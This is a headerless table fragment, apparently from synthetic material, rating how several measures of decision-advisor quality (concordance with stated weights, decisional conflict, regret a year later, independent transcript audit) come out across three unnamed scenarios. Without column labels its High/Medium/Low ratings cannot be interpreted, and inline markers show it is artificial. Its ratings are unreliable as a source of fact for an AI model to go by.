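| Concordance with weights given first | High | Low | Low |
| Low decisional conflict, full scale | Medium | High | High |
| Low decisional conflict, no uncertainty items | High | High | High |
| MyDecisionQuality | High | High | Depends on the user's weights |
| Factual questions the advisor has not seen | High | Medium | Low |
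| Satisfaction straight after the conversation | Medium | High | High |
| Low regret a year later | High, barring bad luck | High if the new weights last | Low, unless the person adapts |
| Independent audit of the transcript | High | Medium | Low |
| Path-specific concordance | High | Low | Low |
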